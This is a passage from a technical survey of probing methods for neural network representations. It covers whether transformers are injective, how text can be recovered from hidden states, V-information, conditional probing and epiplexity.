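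The measures did agree that stopping training too early hurt and that a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) helped. Smaller probes generally did better under both, although those with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat still simpler ones. So the largest probes did not score best even on gain, which comes from the paper that recommended the best-performing probe regardless of size.

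Researchers have not settled this dispute. Barez and colleagues present control tasks as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's capacity, and interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, report that researchers still disagree about whether to use the simplest probe or the most expressive one. They tested a linear probe and a series of larger ones on image-recognition networks. The larger probes recovered more of the input wherever a layer had compressed it, but in 18 of 20 cases, using the largest probe instead of the linear one did not change whether more of the input could be recovered from the trained or the random version of a layer.

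## Whether language models preserve everything in their input

Theorem 1 assumes that a model never gives the same vector to two different sentences or positions. Pimentel and colleagues supported this assumption in 2020 with a short counting argument. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it for left-to-right transformers, the type behind most current language models. The proof concerns idealised networks that compute with unlimited precision, and it does not establish every form of the equality that the objection uses.

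### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim is that a model's vectors contain no more information about a property than the sentence does, or $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. This follows from the data-processing inequality alone, because the model computes its vectors only from the sentence. It holds even for a network that turns every sentence into a row of zeros. The bound does not support the objection by itself, because it allows some networks to discard more of the sentence than others. If they did, their vectors' mutual information with a property would differ, and measuring it would tell us something about the networks.

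The objection needs equality. For all of a sentence's vectors taken together, injectivity guarantees it. A few exceptions would do little harm, though. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of sentences, weighted by how often they occur, have the same vectors as some other sentence, and that the property has $m$ possible labels. The information lost is then

$$I(T;S)-I(T;R)=I(T;S\mid R)\le\varepsilon\log_2 m,$$

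since nothing is lost where the vectors identify the sentence, and at most $\log_2 m$ bits are lost elsewhere. With 16 part-of-speech tags and one such sentence in 10,000, the loss is at most 0.0004 bits.

Equality is a much stronger claim for a single token's vector, because that one vector must identify the whole sentence and the token's position in it. The looked-up vectors at the bottom of a network together preserve everything, since in order they identify every token in the sentence. But the looked-up vector for "love" is the same in every sentence, so it can't identify the sentence by itself. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's contextual vectors, each of which can draw on the words on both sides, are never the same in two different sentences.

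Their assumption, as written, is false for a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama, because each token's vector depends only on the text up to and including that token. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but as the first word it gets the same vector in both, so no probe can use that vector to tell which it is. The most that can hold for the token at position $i$ is $I(T;R_i)=I(T;S_{\le i})$, where $S_{\le i}$ is the text so far. Only the last token's vector can identify the entire text.

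### Why the counting argument is not a proof

The 2020 argument shows only that every sentence could have its own vector, because the set of sentences is countable and the set of vectors is not. A given network may still map different sentences to the same vector. For example, a network whose weights are all zero maps every sentence to the same vector, even though it has the same vector space available.

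The comparison with vectors drawn at random from a bell curve has a similar weakness. Independent random draws almost never coincide, but a network's vectors are not independent, because the same weights produce all of them, often from nearly identical sentences. Several of the steps also merge different inputs. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each one, so two vectors that differ only by a constant shift come out the same. The assumption was plausible, but someone still had to show that these steps do not together erase the difference between two sentences.

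### The proof for left-to-right transformers

Nikolaou and colleagues consider all prompts up to some maximum length, written in a finite vocabulary. For a prompt $s$ and a network with weights $\theta$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's vector at the final layer. Two different prompts collide if they have the same $r$.

Their main tool is a property of real-analytic functions. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series, as polynomials and exponentials do. Such a function cannot be zero over a whole region unless it is zero everywhere. For instance, $\theta^2-1$ is zero at only two points. With more variables, the zeros can form curves or surfaces, but these have measure zero, which means they take up no volume. A point drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, therefore has zero probability of landing on them.

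The proof first shows that a transformer's vectors are real-analytic functions of its weights. Each component is built from additions, multiplications, exponentials, divisions by quantities that are never zero, and smooth activation functions, and combining such pieces preserves the property. Now fix two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and define

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

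This function is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. Because it is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the looked-up token and position vectors, and give these different values. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide also has measure zero. Standard random initialisation therefore avoids this set with probability one.

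Nikolaou and colleagues prove that if the initial weights have a density, the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent replaces the weights $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. Except on a set of measure zero, this map can stretch and bend small regions of weights but cannot flatten them to zero volume. So if the weights had a density before the step, they still have one afterwards.

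Every token is the last token of the text up to that point, so the theorem gives $I(T;R_i)=I(T;S_{\le i})$ at every position of the final layer. Taken together, the final-layer vectors have the same mutual information with $T$ as the full sentence does. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the other layers, showing that for each layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give no collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends it to the model's next-token probabilities, which also identify the entire prompt in the idealised setting.

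### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair of prompts in a set of 100,000 drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. This took about 5 billion comparisons per layer and found no collisions, where a collision meant a distance below 0.000001. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly code snippets that differed only in blank lines at the end.

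They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B this gave over 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. In another test, they put 10,000 Wikipedia passages in front of the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The next word was "dog" every time, so the models did not need the passage to predict it. The last-token vectors still differed by at least 3.5 in Mistral's final layer and 6.2 in Llama's.

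These samples are tiny compared with the number of possible prompts, so the tests can support the theorem but cannot replace it. Von Strauss also found that in Llama and Qwen models the vectors get longer with depth, while the distances between them stay roughly constant relative to their average length. The growth in distance from layer to layer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Nikolaou and colleagues' interpretation that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts.

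### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires smooth activation functions. It does not cover the older ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero, because ReLU is zero over a whole region without being zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 well-known models they surveyed use smooth activations. But their list includes mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, which send each token to a few selected sub-networks. A small change in the weights can switch the selection abruptly, so these models are not real-analytic, as the proof requires, whatever activation they use.

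The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, with or without random batches. Von Strauss argues that it extends to Adam, a more common training method, but not to training that clips weights or gradients or updates the weights in low precision, as much practical training does. The theorem covers left-to-right models, not BERT, the model that Pimentel and colleagues wrote about. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a related result by Denis Sutter and colleagues, who needed it for a theorem about alignment maps. They proved that all of a transformer's vectors together identify the input, but only before training.

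A more basic problem is that the later proofs, like the 2020 argument, treat weights and vectors as exact real numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a model's weights can take only finitely many values, and any finite set has measure zero. Even if the weights that produce collisions have measure zero, they could therefore include every set of weights a computer can store.

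Some long prompts must share a last-token vector, because there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so in the common 16-bit format it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or nearly 17 bits per token, so the possible prompts of 3,900 tokens already outnumber the possible vectors, and the model accepts prompts many times longer. Almost all of these prompts are meaningless strings, so the count does not show that any two real texts share a last-token vector. It also does not affect the claim about all vectors together, since each new token adds another vector of up to 65,536 bits.

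Rounding to fewer bits, or quantisation, makes collisions more likely, but the effect depends on whether the weights or the vectors are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the vectors and found no collisions at 8 bits. At 4 bits, where each entry has only 16 possible values, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. He also derived a condition under which rounding is safe. Rounding to multiples of $\delta$ moves each of the $d$ entries by at most $\delta/2$, and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two vectors at distance $m$ therefore stay distinct if $\delta<m/\sqrt{d}$. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where $\sqrt{d}=64$, rounding cannot cause collisions if $\delta$ is less than 1/64 of the smallest distance between any two vectors.

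### Recovering the text

Injectivity means that an inverse function exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that computes it from the model and the vectors at every position in one layer. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed vector at the first position. It keeps that token, finds the second in the same way, and continues to the end of the prompt. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it needs at most $n$ times as many tests as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

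SIPIT recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked, but took 3,890 seconds. SIPIT also perfectly recovered 50 ten-token prompts with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

The step-by-step search needs a vector for every position. For a ten-token Mistral prompt, SIPIT needs at most 320,000 tests. With only the last token's vector, an exhaustive search would have to cover about $10^{45}$ possible prompts. The theorem covers this case too, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work.

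In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) tested how much of a text can be recovered from the last token's vector. He froze each language model and trained a decoder to reconstruct the input from that vector alone. The table shows the percentage of tokens the decoder recovered from ordinary web text of different lengths.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
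|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

Badger's percentages measure how much of a text a particular decoder recovered with limited computing, so a low score does not show that the rest of the text is missing from the vector. He defines a model as invertible in practice only if someone can find the inverse within about 24 hours on one H100 chip. His conclusion that language models' vectors "typically contain relatively little input information" therefore only seems to contradict the theorem. He accepts that on any finite collection of texts, practically every model gives each text its own vector.

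The model's training also affected how much the decoder recovered. In Badger's own small transformers, the decoder recovered 5.0% of 512 tokens from a model trained to predict the next word, and 33.5% from a model of the same size trained to make its input recoverable. It recovered 4.7% from an untrained transformer and exactly the same percentage from an untrained network of a different design, which suggests that the decoder was doing little more than guessing a common token.

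How much text can be recovered from the same vectors depends heavily on the method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2's vectors at all positions. They searched for a continuous vector that reproduced the observed one, then tested the tokens nearest to it. On web text, they recovered 35.0% of prompts exactly with 600 search steps and 100 candidate tokens, 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most of their method's errors were on common function words, whose looked-up vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered every prompt on which they compared the two methods.

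Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, found a similar dependence on the probe with much sparser data. They used only records of which sub-networks a mixture-of-experts model had selected for each token. Earlier work with logistic regression, a linear probe, had recovered only a limited amount of text from such records. A three-layer MLP identified 63.1% of tokens, and a transformer that read the records of 32 tokens together identified 91.2%. Hewitt and Liang's doubt about probes applies here too, because some of the transformer's advantage may come from knowledge of English that it learned from its 100 million tokens of training text.

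### Consequences for the objection

For left-to-right transformers, the objection's premise is now well supported. Each vector preserves only the text up to its position, rather than the whole sentence. On real computers, different inputs can occasionally produce the same vector, but by the bound above, such rare collisions barely change the mutual information. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing", and they regard injectivity as a sound foundation for probing.

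Injectivity supports probing only in a limited sense. It rules out the possibility that a probe failed because the information was missing from the vectors, but it also means that a successful probe has not discovered information that might have been absent, which is how such results are usually interpreted. The theorem also holds at initialisation, before the network has seen any text, and training does not destroy what was already preserved. The presence of information about syntax, or any other property of the text, is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything.

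This also helps the defenders of probing, since any reliable difference between the probe scores of trained and untrained networks must then come from something else. The inversion experiments suggest possible sources. Even when the vectors identify the text completely, how much of it a method recovers depends on how much computation it can use, its design and the way the network arranges its vectors.

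## First reply: probes measure usable information

The most direct reply to Pimentel and colleagues accepts their theorem but denies that probing should measure mutual information. Mutual information measures what an observer could learn if it knew the true distribution and had unlimited computing power. A linear probe is far more limited, and what it can extract from a vector depends on how the network has arranged the information there. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined a version of information for observers with limited computing power. Hewitt and colleagues then argued that probing experiments estimate this quantity.

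### V-information

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a probe family. Each member $f$ gives a probability to every label, either after seeing a vector $r$, written $f[r]$, or without any input, written $f[\varnothing]$. The best cross-entropies that the family can achieve with and without the representation are

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](t)\right],\qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](t)\right],$$

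where inf stands for the lowest value that the family reaches or can get arbitrarily close to. The V-information from $R$ to $T$ is the number of bits that the family saves by seeing the representation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R).$$

Xu and colleagues require the family to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If some member outputs a distribution $P$ for some input, the family must also contain a member that outputs $P$ for every input and when given no input. A probe can then ignore the representation, so access to it cannot make the best cross-entropy worse, and V-information is never negative. Linear probes and MLPs satisfy the condition because training can set the weights on the input to zero. Hewitt and colleagues use a version of the condition that covers several inputs, and their example of a family that fails it is MLPs whose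 first layer has fixed random weights. If such a probe receives two vectors, the fixed layer mixes them, so the probe cannot ignore one and use the other.

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, V-information is mutual information. A probe's cross-entropy equals $H(T\mid R)$ plus its average divergence from the true probabilities. Some function in $\mathcal{V}$ outputs the true probabilities, so its divergence is zero and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)$. Likewise, the best prediction without input gives $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)=H(T)$. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a paper on Hume and causal learning, points out that a family at the other extreme, which contains only constant predictions, gains nothing from any input.

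Most probe families lie in between. A linear probe can still output any fixed distribution over the labels, or come arbitrarily close to it, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)=H(T)$ and

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T)=I(T;R)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,f)\right].$$

By Theorem 1, any difference in V-information between injective representations of a sentence comes from the divergence term, which Pimentel and colleagues treated as error. Both groups can therefore run the same experiment and report the same number, the labels' entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy. Pimentel and colleagues take it as a lower bound on mutual information, and Hewitt and colleagues as an estimate of how much of the information a particular family of probes can use.

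Some familiar scores are also forms of V-information. Xu and colleagues show that if the property is a number and the family consists of linear predictions with normally distributed error of fixed variance, V-information equals $R^2$ (the share of variance that the best linear regression explains) multiplied by the total variance.

Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of the predicted probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, the estimate from $N$ independent examples is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, within

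$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the true V-information. Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can match random signs on $N$ examples, much as a control task measures how well a probe can learn random labels. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as much data halves the bound. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best member of the family for the data.

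### How computation creates usable information

Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection with an encrypted document. The encrypted and the readable version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because an observer with unlimited computing power could break the code. Anyone else would much rather have the readable version. Xu and colleagues make the same point about RSA, a widely used encryption method. If $t$ is the decryption function, $X$ the encrypted text, $Y$ a label such as its topic, and $\mathcal{V}$ a class of ordinary language-processing models, then

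$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X)\to Y)>I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)\approx 0.$$

So the data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Hewitt and colleagues argue that BERT's processing of a sentence is likewise useful because it makes properties such as part of speech easier to read from the vectors, and that probes measure this effect. An arbitrary numbering of sentences preserves just as much mutual information, but a linear probe could predict almost nothing from it.

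The inequality for mutual information still holds. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with V-information, explains that transforming the input creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues say that computation can "create usable information", which is compatible with the inequality because their claim is only about usable information.

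Xu and colleagues compared mutual information with V-information on short videos of two moving digits. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, which therefore could not show which frames were close together in time. Mutual information likewise cannot distinguish the layers of an injective network. V-information, with an image-prediction network as the predictive family, still recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart, although the estimates were irregular because the network overfitted.

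### Two bits and their exclusive-or

As a smaller example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair bits, and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The label's entropy is 1 bit, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third feature leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, because the product is a function of the other two features.

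| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | Label | $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of linear probes. With two possible labels, such a probe computes a score $z=a_1x_1+a_2x_2+b$ and gives label 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Without input, the best it can do is to give both labels a probability of one half, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)=1$ bit. Write $z_{01}$ for the score when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, and so on, and let $\ell(u)=\log_2(1+e^u)$. The probe's cross-entropy from the two bits is then

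$$\tfrac14\left[\ell(z_{00})+\ell(-z_{01})+\ell(-z_{10})+\ell(z_{11})\right].$$

Because the score is linear, $z_{00}+z_{11}$ and $z_{01}+z_{10}$ both equal $a_1+a_2+2b$. The four numbers inside $\ell$ therefore add up to zero, so their average is zero. The function $\ell$ is convex (it curves upwards), so the average of its four values is at least its value at the average, $\ell(0)=1$. So no linear probe can get below 1 bit, and the V-information is zero.

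With the product $x_1x_2$ available, a linear probe can use the score $z=k(x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2-\tfrac12)$. The score is $k/2$ when the label is 1 and $-k/2$ when it is 0, so the cross-entropy is $\log_2(1+e^{-k/2})$. This is about 0.01 bits at $k=10$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the V-information is now 1 bit.

Accuracy would give a different result in the first case. A linear probe that answers 1 whenever either bit is 1 is right three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. But the V-information is still zero, because however confident the probe is, the penalty for its one mistake at least cancels the gain from its three correct answers.

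The result also depends on the family. An MLP with one hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or from the two bits alone, so for MLPs the V-information is 1 bit from the start. Xu and colleagues found the same dependence in fairness research, where researchers train representations to hide attributes such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the attribute was well hidden from the type of network used in training, but other types of network could still recover it. A V-information value therefore means little unless the researcher names the family, and people disagree about how to choose one.

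### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues show that the usual method of subtracting a baseline's score, which they call baselined probing, can undervalue a representation. Suppose that all words are nouns or verbs, equally often, and that one word in five can be either, like "love". Suppose also that a representation gives the tag of these ambiguous words and is blank for all others. It removes 0.2 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the tag, while the word's identity removes 0.8. Baselined probing therefore gives the representation a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, even though it contains exactly the information that the word's identity leaves out.

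Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline vector $B$ joined to the representation $R$, and the other reads $B$ joined to a row of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T\mid B)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B,R).$$

In the example, this is 0.2 bits. Optional ignorance again guarantees that the true value is never negative, so a negative estimate must come from an error in training or sampling. Pimentel and colleagues' comparison of BERT with fastText has no such guarantee when the family is restricted.

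Subtracting the baselined result from the conditional one gives

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B,R),$$

the bits that the baseline adds for a probe that already has the representation. With mutual information this would be zero whenever the baseline is a function of the representation, as it is for Pimentel and colleagues' control functions. With a restricted family it can be positive, because a linear probe may be unable to read the word from a deeper layer even though the layer determines it.

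Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on ELMo with linear probes, using ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table gives V-information in bits for ELMo's two contextual layers.

| Property | Layer 1, baselined | Layer 2, baselined | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
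| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had left open whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better or only makes the word easier to identify. Conditional probing suggests that it does both, since the first layer's lead on the 17 tags shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 but does not disappear. On sentiment, layer 1 drops from 0.18 bits in the baselined result to 0.17 in the conditional one. A true conditional value cannot be lower than the baselined one, so this drop must come from training, sampling or rounding, and differences of 0.01 bits elsewhere in the table deserve little weight.

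The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT with twelve contextual layers. These figures, also in bits, follow from the cross-entropies Hewitt and colleagues report.

| Layer | Part of speech, baselined | Part of speech, conditional | Dependency label, baselined | Dependency label, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
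| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

Measured by baselined probing, RoBERTa loses a fifth of its part-of-speech information between layers 4 and 12, but measured by conditional probing it loses only 3%. The information that fades is mostly what the word's own vector already provides, while the information that comes from context remains accessible through the last layer. Conditioning reduces the decline for dependency labels but does not remove it. It makes little difference for sentiment, where the baselined value falls from 0.181 bits at layer 7 to 0.060 at layer 12 and the conditional value falls from 0.188 to 0.076.

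Conditional gains also depend on the data and the baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies, and then probed them for a quantity that depends on this inference. On test data where measurement noise was more dominant, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (in units of $R^2$), but the most that the input could add to the baseline also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model captured about 95% of what was available in both cases, so the smaller gain does not show that its representation was worse.

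Garg uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem behind the objection, to derive this upper limit for comparison with a probe's score. He also tests stronger baselines than word vectors. Earlier researchers had used probes to predict the coordinates of named places from the vectors of Llama-2, a 2023 model. A baseline that uses only short letter sequences in the names reaches an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world, though the published probes do considerably better. For places in New York City, the baseline reaches 0.33, while the published probes reach 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest, so they provide no clear evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

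### A gain without new information

The exclusive-or example shows the main difficulty with this reply. Given the two bits, their product has 1 bit of conditional V-information about the label for linear probes, but its conditional mutual information with the label is zero. A gain over a baseline therefore does not show that the representation contains any information the baseline lacks.

Some vision transformers make internal routing decisions, such as which sub-network should process an input. A probe is often better at predicting whether the model's answer is correct when it is given these decisions as well as the model's confidence. Researchers commonly conclude that routing contains information about errors that the model's outputs do not. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines this inference.

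Liang and colleagues first give a counterexample in which the baseline $O$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the added feature is $R=O^2$. The label is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-O^2})$, which is about 0.73 when $O$ is −1 or 1 and 0.5 when it is 0. A linear probe on $O$ alone cannot fit this pattern, because its predicted probability can only rise with $O$, fall with $O$ or stay constant. By symmetry and convexity, its best option is to predict the average, about 0.65, for every $O$. A probe that also reads $O^2$ can match the true probabilities exactly, which lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.0257 nats (0.037 bits), even though $O$ already determines $O^2$.

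This gain is the difference between the best possible probes of each kind, so more data cannot remove it. Padding the baseline with zeros to give both probes the same number of parameters does not remove it either, because the extra weights multiply only zeros. The gain also does not require the feature to be an exact function of the baseline. When Liang and colleagues add independent noise to $O^2$, the gain shrinks gradually, but the feature still contributes no new information.

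A defender of V-information can accept all of this, because a gain in V-information, as defined, need not reflect new information. A linear probe cannot compute squares, just as an ordinary reader cannot decrypt a message. If something else does the squaring, linear probes can predict the label more easily, and V-information correctly increases. Liang and colleagues agree that their example is consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' framework, and note that the gain would disappear if the baseline probe could use any function of $O$. The defender can still conclude that the layer makes part of speech more accessible to a linear probe than the word vector does, but needs a further argument to claim that the layer contains part-of-speech information that the word vector lacks.

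A later layer can contain information that a single word's looked-up vector lacks, because the looked-up vector for "love" contains nothing about the words around it. But a conditional gain of 0.22 bits may combine information about the neighbouring words with information about the word itself that a linear probe could not extract from the looked-up vector, and the method does not separate the two. Compared with the whole sentence, the layer adds no information and only makes existing information easier to extract.

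In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, for example, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) predicted how strongly audiobook readers had stressed each word, on a three-step scale. A linear probe was correct for 66.7% of words using the contextual vectors of Qwen3.8 27B, and for 62.9% using its context-free vectors. They conclude that the contextual vectors contain information about emphasis beyond the identity of the word. However, a network that read whole sentences in both directions, with a random vector for each word, reached 66.6% without any pretrained model. So a larger classifier trained on the emphasis labels could reach that accuracy from the sequence of words alone. Qwen put some of this information into a single vector that a linear probe can read.

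Liang and colleagues' main experiment reveals a different problem, which is harder for a defender of V-information to accept. They kept the real confidence and routing values of six models but replaced the labels with random ones, whose probabilities were a logistic function of confidence alone. Even a linear probe could therefore predict the new labels as well as possible from confidence, and routing had no additional V-information. A comparison of linear probes correctly found no gain in any of 600 tests, but a comparison of MLPs falsely reported a gain in 308 of them.

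The cause was the rule for stopping training. The software kept the version of each MLP with the highest accuracy on validation data, but the comparison used measures of the predicted probabilities, including cross-entropy. Two versions can have the same accuracy and very different probabilities, and the rule tended to stop training the baseline probe too early. Under this rule, random noise in place of the routing values produced false gains just as readily. When Liang and colleagues trained the probes for a fixed time and selected versions by cross-entropy, false gains fell from 50 in 120 tests to none. However, the corrected comparison had little power and missed a real but small signal of about 0.005 nats in all 40 attempts. A reported gain can therefore be real for the probe family without being new information, or it can reflect a badly trained baseline, and these two cases need different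 checks.

### Epiplexity and the cost of finding a predictor

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) challenge the general idea that a deterministic transformation cannot add information. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. Both the rules and the learning algorithm have short descriptions, so by the classical measures the trained program contains hardly any information beyond them. Yet it plays at a superhuman level, and its weights take up megabytes. Finzi and colleagues argue that this apparent paradox arises because the classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

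Their alternative considers only programs that finish within a time limit $T$. For data $X$, they choose the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its predictions. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that the limited observer can find in it. The second term, at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable.

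Deterministic computation can increase both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into $n$ bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones. For an observer with unlimited computation, the output has at most $k$ bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers restricted to polynomial time, the entropy rises by nearly $n-k$ bits, provided that such generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume. But the epiplexity of the output stays close to constant, so the added information is noise to these observers.

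They trained language models on cellular automata to see when computation adds structure. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updated every cell 48 times, based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the final row from the first. They quickly learned to do this for rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they improved steadily throughout training, and the data had high epiplexity. The three rules are almost equally short and use the same amount of computation, so we can't conclude that a network has made its input easier to use just because it has processed it.

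Finzi and colleagues see V-information as a related idea with some shortcomings. They observe that Xu and colleagues did not explicitly prove that V-information can violate the data-processing inequality, although the exclusive-or calculation does prove it for linear probes. They also object that V-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable, not how much structure the predictor had to contain. Their most important criticism for probing is that a family $\mathcal{V}$ limits what a predictor can compute but ignores how much data and training it takes to find that predictor, so the best member may be one that only unlimited data or training would reach. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that V-information does not measure how efficiently a probe learns from examples. Two layers can therefore have the same V-information even if a probe needs a thousand labelled words to extract it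 from one and a million to extract it from the other.

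## Second reply: probes measure how much an observer must learn

V-information assumes an observer who already has the best probe in the family, and mutual information assumes one who knows even more, the true probability of every label for every sentence. A real probe has to learn the relation between vectors and labels from examples. The second reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that probing should measure how much learning this takes.

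### What mutual information gives away

In a large collection of mathematical statements, half of them true and half false, let $S$ be the text of a statement and $T$ whether it is true. The text determines whether the statement is true, so $H(T\mid S)=0$ and $I(T;S)=H(T)=1$ bit, and a proof can add no information. By this measure, the text of Fermat's Last Theorem already contained full information about its truth in 1637, although mathematicians did not prove it until the 1990s. Finzi and colleagues list mathematics among the cases that classical information theory describes badly, because mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information.

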